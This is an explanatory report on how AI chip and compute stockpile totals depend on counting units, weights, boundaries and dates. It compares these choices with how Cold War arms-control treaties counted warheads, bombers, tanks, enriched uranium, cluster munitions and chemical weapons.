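# Counting AI compute: units and double-counting in reports of chips, clusters and other stockpiles

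## What does a stockpile total depend on?

AI compute is the hardware on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it consists of AI chips, processors that do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. A stockpile total expresses a holding of compute as one number. Export-control agencies want such totals to see whether their restrictions work, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a credible figure, American policy is based on hunches. People drafting AI treaties need a unit in which to state a limit, researchers use totals to study the pace of AI progress, and investors use them to judge demand.

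In October 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, announced that his company had shipped 6 million Blackwells. Blackwell was then Nvidia's newest generation of GPU (graphics processing unit, its name for its AI chips). Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of chip sales, records the same shipments as 3 million. The totals differ because each Blackwell package holds two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted the pieces while Epoch counts the packages. Huang told the audience that each Blackwell contains two GPUs, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*, and small print on his slide gave the same rule.

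Epoch also calculates its own figure, 2.54 million, by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. This figure and the 3 million are both attempts to measure the same quantity in the same unit, so better data on prices would bring them together, but it would not narrow the gap between 3 million and 6 million.

### From die to data centre

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Compute dies do the arithmetic, and other dies do supporting work. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, describe the design of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as two large compute dies flanked by two smaller dies that move data in and out. A count of dies normally includes only compute dies.

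A chip is the finished package of one or more compute dies joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps data close to where the calculations happen. Usage varies here too. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses "AI accelerator" only for the device that a manufacturer builds the packaged chip into, while Epoch treats "chip" and "accelerator" as synonyms.

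A server is a machine that holds several chips, often eight, along with the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that send them work. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s, Nvidia's main chip of 2023 and 2024, sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone.

A rack is a cabinet of servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips on 18 trays, and its wiring lets them share work so quickly that Nvidia describes the rack as "a single, massive GPU". Huang also called it "one GPU" on stage. A report could therefore count the same rack as 1, 72 or 144 GPUs, depending on whether it counts racks, chips or the two dies in each chip, and Nvidia has set a precedent for each count.

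A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. It is hard to say where one cluster ends. Epoch AI notes that the more than 500 "AI supercomputers" in its dataset are sometimes called GPU clusters or AI data centres, and Huang's talk covered network equipment that joins several data centres together.

A data centre is the building, with its power supply, cooling and storage. Epoch AI estimates that it draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside, so a total in watts needs to be labelled as chip power or site power.

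### Speed, stocks and flows

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP without the "per second", which is easily confused with FLOP/s in print, is an amount of work, such as all the arithmetic used to train a model. A chip's speed limits how much work it can do in a year, but the actual amount depends on how many hours it runs and how well the software keeps it busy.

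Speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise and the calculations faster. Epoch AI reports that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, and that the formats commonly used for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it should do about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. But Nvidia's headline speed for 16-bit numbers is also 1,979 trillion. That figure applies only with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips work because half the values in a fixed pattern are zero, and Patel and colleagues say that nobody uses it. A report that gives only "1,979 trillion" could therefore mean the ordinary 8-bit speed or the 16-bit speed with sparsity.

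A stock is the amount that exists on a given date, while a flow is the amount made, shipped or used over a period. For example, NVIDIA has said that about 1,000 GB300 racks come off the production lines each week, which is a flow of about 72,000 chips a week at 72 chips per rack. A stock equals all past additions minus whatever owners have retired.

The total stock of computing power and the amount sold each quarter can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. These rates would be compatible even if they covered the same period, because sales surged in 2023 and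 have grown more slowly since. After a surge, each quarter's sales are still large compared with everything sold earlier, so the stock grows faster than sales for a while. Confusing the two rates would cause a large error in a forecast, since over three years the first implies 36-fold growth and the second 16-fold.

A flow needs a start and an end. In his talk, Huang spoke of half a trillion dollars of Blackwell and Rubin business over the next five quarters. Wccftech reported that Nvidia then corrected him, saying that the sum covered all of 2025 and 2026, that about 30% of it had already shipped, and that it included networking products as well as chips.

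### Quantity times weight

Totals of this sort all have the same form. Take each type of object, multiply its quantity by a weight, and add up the results:

Total = (quantity of type 1 × weight of type 1) + (quantity of type 2 × weight of type 2) + …

Whoever draws up a stockpile total has to choose what counts as one object, how much weight each type gets, which objects to include, and what date the total is for. People with the same information can make each of these choices differently. A simple count is the special case in which every type has a weight of 1.

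The discrepancy in the Blackwell case came from whether dies or chips were counted. Both counts give the same computing power if each is multiplied by the speed of the unit counted, since 6 million dies at half a chip's speed equal 3 million chips at full speed. The main danger is multiplying the 6 million from the keynote by the speed per chip from a specification sheet, which doubles the computing power and leaves no sign of the mistake in the result.

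The choice of weight can affect a total even more than the choice of object to count. Epoch AI estimates that about 416,000 of Google's TPU v5e chips and about 551,000 of Nvidia's H100s and H200s shipped in the first quarter of 2024. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own AI chip. The table compares the two shipments under four weights, with shares calculated from Epoch's estimates. H100-equivalents express computing power as the number of H100s with the same peak speed, here in 8-bit formats.

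| Weight given to each chip | TPU v5e | H100 and H200 | TPU v5e share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (head count) | 416,000 | 551,000 | 43% |
| Speed, in H100-equivalents | 83,000 | 551,000 | 13% |
| Rated power | 94 MW | 385 MW | 20% |
| Price | $1.1 billion | $13.8 billion | 8% |

Google's chip makes up nearly half of this pair's total in some rows and less than a tenth in others. Which row to use depends on the question. A grid operator has good reason to care about the third row and an investor about the fourth, but an export-control agency could not use either to learn how much computation the buyers could do.

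Growth rates also depend on how chips are weighted. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026 when counted in chips but doubled in computing power, because the mix moved towards more powerful TPUs. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports a wider gap. World capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 when chips are weighted by how many requests they can serve at once while a model runs long tasks as an agent, compared with 2.6-fold when they are weighted by peak 8-bit speed.

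Li's weight includes memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for this kind of work and which peak speed ignores. But it is still a model of performance. The Russian trade-press summary *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes that Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput when Epoch checked the model against a real system, Kimi K3. The 4.6 figure deserves less confidence than the 2.6 figure, though it may be closer to what a company serving agents wants to know.

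A total's boundary determines whose hardware counts, where it must be and what condition it must be in. Huang's 6 million excluded China. The customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* count compute by location, and put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's estimate for China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counts chips inside the country, whether bought legally, smuggled or made there, plus chips abroad that Chinese users reach remotely. That is a reasonable way to estimate what Chinese developers can do, but the figure is poorly suited to comparison with a location-only total for another country, because any of the remote chips in that country would be counted in both.

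A stockpile total also depends on the condition of the chips it counts, such as whether they are installed or retired, and this is the part of the boundary that readers are most likely to miss. Epoch AI aims to count chips that a supplier has delivered, ready for installation, even if no data centre has switched them on yet. It does not subtract retired chips, because recent sales are much larger than old ones, which holds only while sales keep growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which assigns chips to the companies whose work runs on them, allows for a lag of several months between sale and use. GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026* quotes Nvidia's finance chief on newly announced projects amounting to five million GPUs, but these are plans for chips that nobody has built, so they don't belong in any stock.

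A stockpile total depends partly on its date. A stock that doubles every seven months grows by about 35% in three months, so a total that is three months out of date is about a quarter too low. That error is bigger than the 15% difference between Nvidia's disclosure and Epoch's own estimate of Blackwell shipments.

### Double-counting and omission

Double-counting means including the same object or capacity more than once in a total, and omission means leaving out something inside the boundary.

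An inventory might list an NVL72 rack, with the computing power of 72 chips, and then list the 72 chips inside it on another line. The total would be 144 chips' worth of computing power, twice the real amount, and correcting it would mean removing one of the lines. A count of the dies in the rack also comes to 144, because each chip has two, but it includes each die only once, so it just needs converting to chips. Huang's 6 million also needed conversion and contained no duplicates.

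An omission can be hard to tell from a boundary. Epoch AI's sales database leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and those of Intel and several start-ups. Epoch estimates that the missing chips probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The gap is a boundary because Epoch declares it, but it is an omission for a reader who takes the database as a count of every AI chip in the world.

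A rule that prevents double-counting can cause other chips to be left out. Suppose a reporting scheme has chip makers exclude every chip bound for a server, because companies that sell servers will report the chips inside. This prevents the chip maker and the server maker from reporting the same chip. But other firms assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI, and some of the largest cloud companies assemble their own. A cloud company that builds servers only for itself sells none, so it reports nothing under this rule, and its chips are missing from the total. If the scheme instead requires every company that handles a chip to report it, the total includes those chips, but a chip that passes from Nvidia through an assembler to a cloud company is counted three times.

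## Why do counts of the same weapons give different totals?

Governments argued over how to count weapons long before anyone counted AI chips. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear arms, and the alliances they led, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, negotiated limits on tanks, guns and aircraft in Europe. In both cases each side had to state what it held, and careful counts of the same forces gave very different totals.

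### One arsenal, six totals

The US nuclear arsenal is a good test case because the United States publishes more about its nuclear weapons than any other nuclear-armed state. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates the arsenal's size in January 2026. The treaty and yield totals below are calculations from the chapter's figures.

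| What the total counts | United States, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intact warheads, including retired ones | 5,042 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 |
| Warheads under the New START treaty's rules | about 1,420 |
| Missile launchers and bombers | 745 |
| Explosive yield at maximum settings | 670 to 777 megatons |

The stockpile consists of the warheads that the armed forces could use. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), it includes active warheads, which are ready for use or serve as spares, and inactive ones, which are kept in a depot without their tritium, a gas that the weapon needs and that decays over time. Retired warheads are not part of the stockpile, even though they are still intact. The department's official count for September 2023 was 3,748, only 40 more than outside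 analysts had published, which is good reason to trust the estimates for the United States.

The top two rows differ by 1,342 warheads, which are retired and waiting to be dismantled at a plant in Texas. Dismantling removes a warhead from the count but does not destroy its plutonium. Kristensen and Korda report that nearly 20,000 pits, the plutonium cores of old warheads, are stored at the same plant. If each intact warhead also contains one pit, a count of pits would total about 25,000.

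"Deployed" can include weapons that are not loaded on a missile or aircraft. The 1,770 deployed US warheads consist of about 400 on land-based missiles, 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and 100 tactical bombs at air bases in Europe. US bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, but *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts the 300 at bomber bases as deployed because crews could load them quickly.

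New START, a US–Russian treaty of 2010, counted warheads differently. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that the treaty's warhead total was the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. With 1,370 warheads on missiles and around 50 deployed US bombers, the rule gives about 1,420. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a specialist website, reported that the last total the United States declared, for 1 March 2023, was 1,419. The difference of 350 between 1,770 and 1,420 is almost entirely due to definition, because the treaty total leaves out the 100 tactical bombs and the 300 weapons at bomber bases but adds 50 for the bombers.

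Counts of delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry the warheads, also vary. The March 2023 declaration listed 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The 745 in the table is the sum of 400 land-based missiles, 65 bombers and 280 submarine missiles. The 280 is the number all 14 submarines could carry, although two are usually in long-term maintenance with no missiles on board.

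Yield is the energy of an explosion, measured by the weight of TNT that would release as much energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. To get the total, we multiply the number of warheads of each type by that type's maximum yield and add the results, just as a compute total multiplies chips by peak speed. The total is a range because Kristensen and Korda give a single count of 305 bombs assigned to the B-2A bomber, covering both a 400-kiloton model and one with a maximum of 50 kilotons. Crews can also set some weapons to a lower yield, in one case 0.3 kilotons. With every adjustable weapon at its lowest setting, the total could be as low as about 570 megatons.

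Whether an arsenal grew can depend on whether it is measured by number of weapons or by total yield. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists both for the early Cold War. Between 1960 and 1961, the number of US weapons rose from 18,638 to 22,229 while their total yield fell from 20,491 megatons to 10,948, so the average yield per weapon fell by more than half. The number of weapons kept rising until it peaked at 31,255 in 1967, but total yield never returned to its 1960 level.

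Adding up megatons may not be the right way to measure an arsenal either, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Cold War analysts often used "equivalent megatonnage", which raises each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds before adding. One 1-megaton bomb scores 1. Eight 125-kiloton bombs have the same combined yield, but they score 0.25 each, or 2 together, and are about twice as effective at destroying cities.

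### What a bomber counts as

New START's one-warhead rule for bombers replaced the rule in START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber. According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website, the first 150 US heavy bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each. The corresponding number for Soviet bombers was eight. A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one.

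New START no longer counted heavy bombers differently by type. Article III attributes one warhead to each deployed heavy bomber, regardless of what it can carry, according to the copy of the treaty published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group.

The table applies both rules to the 65 nuclear-capable bombers the United States has today: 46 B-52Hs, which carry up to 20 cruise missiles each, and 19 B-2As, which carry up to 16 bombs each. For simplicity, it treats all 65 as deployed.

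| Method of counting | 46 B-52Hs | 19 B-2As | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START rule | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| Weapons stored at bomber bases | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| START I rule | 460 | 19 | 479 |
| Weapons assigned to the bombers | 500 | 305 | 805 |
| Maximum load | 920 | 304 | 1,224 |

The estimates are approximate, which is why the figure for the B-2As is one bomb more than they can carry. The same aircraft count as 65 or 479 warheads depending on the treaty, and neither figure matches any actual number of weapons.

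The change makes it hard to compare the two treaties. The U.S. Department of State's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* puts the new warhead limit 74% below the START I limit. The percentage is correct, since the limit fell from 6,000 to 1,550, but the treaties counted warheads differently, so the two limits are not in the same unit.

The two treaties also counted missiles differently. START I counted each Trident II submarine missile as eight warheads whatever its real load, which Kristensen and Korda now put at four or five on average. Twelve US submarines can carry 240 of these missiles, which would count as 1,920 warheads under START I but as the roughly 970 actually on board under New START. If each of the 400 land-based missiles counts as one warhead under both treaties, the New START total for the whole strategic force of 2026, including bombers,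 is 970 + 400 + 65 = 1,435, which is 76% below the old limit of 6,000. The START I total is 1,920 + 400 + 479 = 2,799, which is 53% below it. A good part of the apparent reduction comes from the new counting rules.

New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* disputed the claim, made at the time, that the treaty would cut warheads by a third. It argued that, because of the bomber rule, the treaty might not force either side to remove any deployed warheads. The figures for 2026 largely support this argument. The United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, yet it was still within the treaty's limit of 1,550.

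### Why negotiators accepted the wrong numbers

The negotiators of these rules knew how many weapons a B-52 could carry. They accepted a false number partly because inspectors had no good way to check a true one. Bombers are big, few in number and visible to satellites on the runway, but their weapons are kept in bunkers and can be moved. An inspector who finds a bomb bay empty learns only that it is empty that day. To count the weapons themselves, inspectors would have to go through the bunkers and tell one sort of nuclear weapon from another, and no US–Russian treaty has ever set up a general count of stored warheads. Counting aircraft and multiplying by an agreed number was simpler.

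Missiles were easier to count because each side could watch the other's flight tests. START I counted the re-entry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) that a missile released in a test, plus any releases it simulated. The two governments still negotiated some of the numbers. The Trident II had originally flown with 14 re-entry vehicles, but they agreed to count it as carrying eight. By 2010 they were willing to let inspectors count what was on individual missiles, so New START could use actual loads for missiles while keeping a nominal number for bombers.

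The other reason for the low count was that each government wanted to encourage the other to rely on bombers instead of missiles. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and the crew can turn back, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack. A missile arrives in half an hour or less and nobody can recall it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already agreed at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik that a bomber without long-range cruise missiles would count as one warhead. Under New START, each extra warhead on a missile counted toward the limit of 1,550, but a B-52 counted as one warhead even if it carried twenty cruise missiles.

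Both countries also had self-interested reasons to favor this. The United States has a large bomber force, and Russia's 60 bombers have about 586 weapons assigned to them.

The drawback of such a rule is that people can reduce the total without reducing the arsenal. A government that moved 100 warheads from missiles to the storage bunkers of its existing bombers would lower its New START count by 100 and still have every warhead. Kristensen and colleagues call the rule artificial and say their own count of 1,770 is more realistic.

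That is fair, but the two countries could check the treaty count. Before the treaty was suspended, they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications. Outsiders have to base the realistic count on budgets, satellite pictures and private conversations with officials. A government that wants to know whether a rival has broken a promise may find a crude count it can check more useful than a more accurate estimate.

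Russia and the United States no longer have a treaty count. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, the United States stopped publishing its totals that May, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that it was about 4,600. These estimates differ over the facts, so a better definition would not reconcile them.

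### Who had how many tanks?

Each nuclear weapons treaty at least gave both sides the same counting rules. In the argument over conventional forces in Europe, each alliance began by publishing its own table of forces, NATO in November 1988 and the Warsaw Pact in January 1989.

| Source of the figures | NATO tanks | Warsaw Pact tanks | Pact tanks per NATO tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 16,424 | 51,500 | 3.1 |
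| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 30,690 | 59,470 | 1.9 |

The Warsaw Pact counted 8,000 more of its own tanks than NATO did because it used a broader definition. NATO's table covered only main battle tanks and left out those its own members kept in storage. The Pact's table covered tanks of every kind, including light ones, as well as NATO's stored tanks. The broader definition raised the Pact's total by 15% and nearly doubled NATO's. The United States kept large numbers of tanks in European depots for troops who would fly in if war came, so including stored tanks affected NATO's total far more.

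Each side chose a definition that suited it, and each definition was defensible. A tank in a depot can't fight today, but it can fight next week if the crews arrive, so a planner worried about a long war would want to count it.

The totals for artillery differed even more. NATO said it had about 14,500 pieces, while the Pact said NATO had about 57,000. The Pact's count included light mortars, which NATO's table left out. These are tubes that a couple of soldiers can carry, and there are a great many of them.

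Talks on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 countries signed it in November 1990. The negotiators wrote new definitions and then had everyone count again, rather than deciding which of the two tables was right.

A battle tank was defined as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. The Soviet PT-76, a light tank of about 14 tonnes, therefore counted as an armoured combat vehicle, a category with its own limit. Artillery had to have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, which excluded light mortars. To prevent arguments about borderline cases, a protocol listed the existing models in each category by name, so inspectors could look up any vehicle they found.

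The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted stored tanks as well as active ones, but set a lower limit for those in active units. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with no more than 16,500 in active units and the rest in designated storage sites. The overall limit addressed concerns about a long war, while the lower one addressed concerns about a sudden attack. The treaty also excluded some tanks from the count, such as those still in the factory, awaiting export or in museums.

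Even with clear definitions, the parties still argued about where the tanks were and who they belonged to, though no longer about what a tank was. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It then reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence under the navy and argued that their equipment was no longer subject to the limits. The other signatories objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count it.

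### Scores for whole armies

The CFE Treaty set separate limits for tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters, so nobody had to decide how many howitzers equal a helicopter. Analysts who wanted to predict which side would win a war believed they had to make such comparisons.

The best-known method came from the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency in the 1970s. Its analysts scored each weapon against a standard weapon of the same kind, so a tank better than the standard tank might get 1.2. They multiplied the score by a weight for the weapon's category, based largely on the judgement of military officers, and added up the results for a division. They then divided this total by that of a standard US armoured division to get "armoured division equivalents". A Soviet division that scored 0.8 was supposed to have four-fifths of the standard US division's fighting power.

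The choice of category weights can change which of two divisions scores higher. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the standard division has 300 tanks and 100 howitzers, that a rival has 250 tanks and 150 howitzers, and that all the weapons are of standard quality. With a weight of 100 for tanks and 80 for howitzers, the standard division scores 38,000 and the rival 37,000, so the rival is worth 0.97 of a standard division. If officers had given howitzers a weight of 120 instead, the scores would be 42,000 and 43,000, and the rival would be worth 1.02.

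Critics also objected that adding scores means assuming a weapon contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it. Tanks without infantry are vulnerable in a town, and the hundredth tank in a narrow valley mostly adds to congestion. The scores also left out training, supply and command. Barry Posen, a political scientist, argued in the mid-1980s that this made NATO look weaker than it was, because NATO spent more on them than the Pact did. In 1992 Patrick Allen of RAND, a research institute that works for the US military, proposed scores that change with the terrain, the type of battle and the mix of weapons. That makes the comparison more believable, but it gives an army a different score for each battle.

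If the weights stay fixed, the scores can still show whether one army is modernising faster than another. They are also better than a count of divisions, since a Soviet division was smaller than an American one. But people were wrong to read the ratio of two armies' scores as a forecast of who would win. H100-equivalents are calculated in the same way as these scores, except that the weights come from peak speed instead of the officers' judgement.

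### Uranium at 90%

Stocks of enriched uranium are easier to add because every batch contains the same useful substance, in different amounts. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched to 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use material at around 90%.

A weight of HEU is therefore hard to interpret without the enrichment level. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists 472 tons of HEU in the US military stockpile. Based on that figure alone, the stockpile could contain as little as 94 tons of uranium-235, if all the HEU were enriched to 20%, or about 439 tons if it were enriched to 93%.

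The usual remedy is to state the stock as the amount of 90% material that would contain the same uranium-235:

90% equivalent = mass × enrichment ÷ 0.90

The US government has said it held 740.7 tonnes of HEU in 1996, containing 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235. Dividing 620.3 by 0.90 gives 689 tonnes of 90% equivalent, 7% less than the gross weight. The correction is much bigger for a stock with more low-grade material, such as the imaginary one below.

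| Batch | Mass | Uranium-235 | 90% equivalent, by content | 90% equivalent, by work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 90% | 100 kg | 90 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg |
| At 45% | 200 kg | 90 kg | 100 kg | 96 kg |
| At 20% | 900 kg | 180 kg | 200 kg | 179 kg |
| Total | 1,200 kg | 360 kg | 400 kg | 375 kg |

The last column converts each batch into the amount of 90% material that the same enrichment effort would have produced. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units. If the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a kilogram at 90% takes about 193 units and a kilogram at 20% takes about 38. The 900 kg batch therefore represents the work needed for 179 kg of weapon-grade material. This figure is so close to 200 because most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment, when the plant has to process huge quantities of uranium to remove most of the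 unwanted isotope.

The two conversions differ by only 6% for this stock, so the choice between them matters far less than the choice of weights did for armies. But both describe what the material could become. The 900 kg at 20% is not practical bomb material, and a country would need working centrifuges to enrich it further. Even then, it would end up with slightly less than 200 kg, because some of the uranium-235 always stays in the waste.

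## How have treaties kept weapons and their containers from being counted twice?

Weapons can be counted twice even when the terms are clearly defined. Governments can agree on what bombs and bomblets are, yet list bombs on one line of a report and the bomblets inside them on the next. Anyone who adds the two lines counts the bomblets twice. Four reporting regimes, for cluster munitions, chemical weapons, arms transfers and civilian plutonium, handle such overlaps differently.

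### Bombs and bomblets

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans them. Under Article 7, each member must report "the total of all cluster munitions, including explosive submunitions", and give their type and quantity. On the reporting form, officials enter the munitions in one column and the submunitions in another.

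By 2025, 42 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), an annual report by campaigners against the weapons. They destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, an average of 120 each. The 2026 edition gives the same figures, as the Danish aid organisation DanChurchAid reports. They haven't changed because Peru, the last member with a declared stock, finished destroying it in December 2023.

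Adding the two columns would give 180.49 million, which counts each submunition once by itself and again as part of its munition. That sum is less than 1% above the number of submunitions, so the error would be hard to notice. If each munition held only one submunition, the same mistake would double the total.

Comparing a figure from one column with a figure from the other can be much more misleading. The headline of Common Dreams' *750,000 Cluster Munitions Have Been Destroyed* (2012) gives the number of munitions that members of the convention had destroyed. The article then quotes a charity's estimate that the United States, which has not joined, had between 800 million and 1 billion submunitions. A reader who compared the two figures would conclude that members had destroyed less than a thousandth of the American stock. But at 120 submunitions per munition, 750,000 munitions would contain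 about 90 million submunitions, roughly a tenth of that stock.

That conversion is rough because munitions vary so much. An American M26 rocket holds 644 submunitions, while an M483A1 artillery shell holds 88, so members also have to report the type of munition. This variation also helps explain why the convention's limit on stocks kept for training and research applies to submunitions, whose number "shall not exceed the minimum number absolutely necessary", as quoted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Workplan on Stockpile Destruction* (2026). If the limit applied to munitions, a country could keep about seven times as many submunitions by choosing rockets over shells.

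The treaty text published by the UK government extends the ban to bomblets that aircraft release from attached dispensers. These bomblets are not contained in a munition, so a count of munitions alone would leave them out.

Separate columns can't correct for stocks that members leave out. A background paper from the office of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports the destruction of "100%" of stocks, meaning 100% of what members declared. The paper lists 41 members with stocks, while the Monitor lists 42, but its totals of 1.5 million munitions and 178.5 million submunitions match the Monitor's to within rounding.

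The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has a similar reporting rule without the second column. Members report "the total of all stockpiled anti-personnel mines", again by type and quantity. This works well for mines in crates, but some mines come packed inside another weapon. The American ADAM artillery shell, for example, scatters 36 mines. If a member reports a quantity of 1,000 next to "ADAM", this should mean 1,000 mines, in about 28 shells, because members are supposed to count mines. But if the official who filled in the form counted shells, the country has 36,000 mines. A column for containers would let readers check whether the quantity refers to mines or shells.

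### Shells by number, agent by weight

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, the munitions designed to deliver them and the equipment for using those munitions, "together or separately". An empty gas shell is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is a tank of nerve agent. The definition is this broad because otherwise a country could have emptied its shells and claimed to have no chemical weapons. But a filled shell meets the definition twice, once as a munition and once for the chemical inside it.

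The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids double-counting by using different units for chemicals and their containers. Members declare toxic chemicals by weight and munitions by number, along with how much each munition holds. At the Pueblo depot in Colorado, the United States had more than 780,000 shells filled with mustard agent, and Army Technology reports that the agent weighed more than 2,613 tonnes. These are two measurements of one stock, and dividing the weight by the number of shells gives a little over 3 kg of agent per shell.

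Nobody can add tonnes of agent to a number of shells, so this method is harder to misuse than two columns of plain counts. But people can still mistake the two figures for separate stocks. IDSA (2021), an Indian defence institute, writes of over 72,000 tons of agents "and millions of varied weapons systems", without saying that many of those weapons contained some of that agent. Neither figure can replace the other. A count of shells, for example, would miss the agent that the United States also kept in bulk containers.

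The usual worldwide total for chemical weapons is the weight of the agent alone. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of what it calls "stockpiled chemical weapons". India's chemical weapons authority, NACWC, describes this figure as chemical warfare agents declared by eight countries, and SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* uses the clearer unit "agent tonnes". A mustard shell weighs around ten times as much as the agent in it, so anyone who took the 72,304 tonnes for the weight of complete weapons would greatly underestimate the size of the arsenal.

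The convention puts unfilled munitions in a category of their own and measures progress in destroying them by the volume of agent they could hold. This prevents double-counting by keeping empty shells out of the total tonnes of agent, but it also means that a country with a million empty shells would add nothing to that total, which is the best-known figure.

A binary shell contains two less toxic chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent. Counting both chemicals and the agent would be double-counting, because making the agent uses up the chemicals. When scheduling destruction, the convention therefore counts only one of the two chemicals, the "key component", and converts it to the weight of agent it would produce if the reaction worked perfectly.

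In a binary sarin shell, the key component is a liquid called DF, and the other ingredient is mostly rubbing alcohol. Each 100 kg of DF counts as 140 kg of sarin, the amount it would make by molecular weight. The country must also destroy the matching amount of alcohol, but this adds nothing to the count. Like the conversion of uranium to its 90% equivalent, this method measures what the material could become. It somewhat overstates how much sarin a real shell would produce, because the chemicals have only seconds to react.

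People also mistake the OPCW's cumulative total for a current stock. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for model United Nations students, puts the world's declared stockpile at 72,304 tonnes "as of 31st August 2025". Countries had declared that amount over the years, but none of it remained on that date, because the United States had destroyed its last rocket in July 2023.

### Missiles and launchers in one line

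The UN Register of Conventional Arms mostly records arms transfers rather than the weapons countries hold. Each year, governments report the weapons they exported and imported the year before, in seven categories that range from battle tanks to missiles. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the Register covers about 90% of the global arms trade by volume.

The last category, VII, covers rockets and missiles with a range of at least 25 km. It also covers the equipment for launching them, "if not covered by categories I through VI". So an object goes in category VII only if it doesn't belong in an earlier one.

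Small warships show why the clause is needed. A US export regulation with very similar categories, reproduced by CustomsMobile, treats any armed vessel of 750 tons or more as a warship. A smaller one qualifies if it can launch torpedoes or missiles with a range of at least 25 km. A 400-ton patrol boat might be a warship only because of its missile launchers. If the seller reported the boat under warships and the launchers under missiles, the launchers would appear in the Register twice, so the clause keeps them out of the missile category. Similarly, a truck that fires rockets counts as artillery, while its longer-range rockets count as missiles.

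A count of ships alone doesn't show how many launchers they carry. A patrol boat with four launch tubes and a destroyer with ninety each count as one warship.

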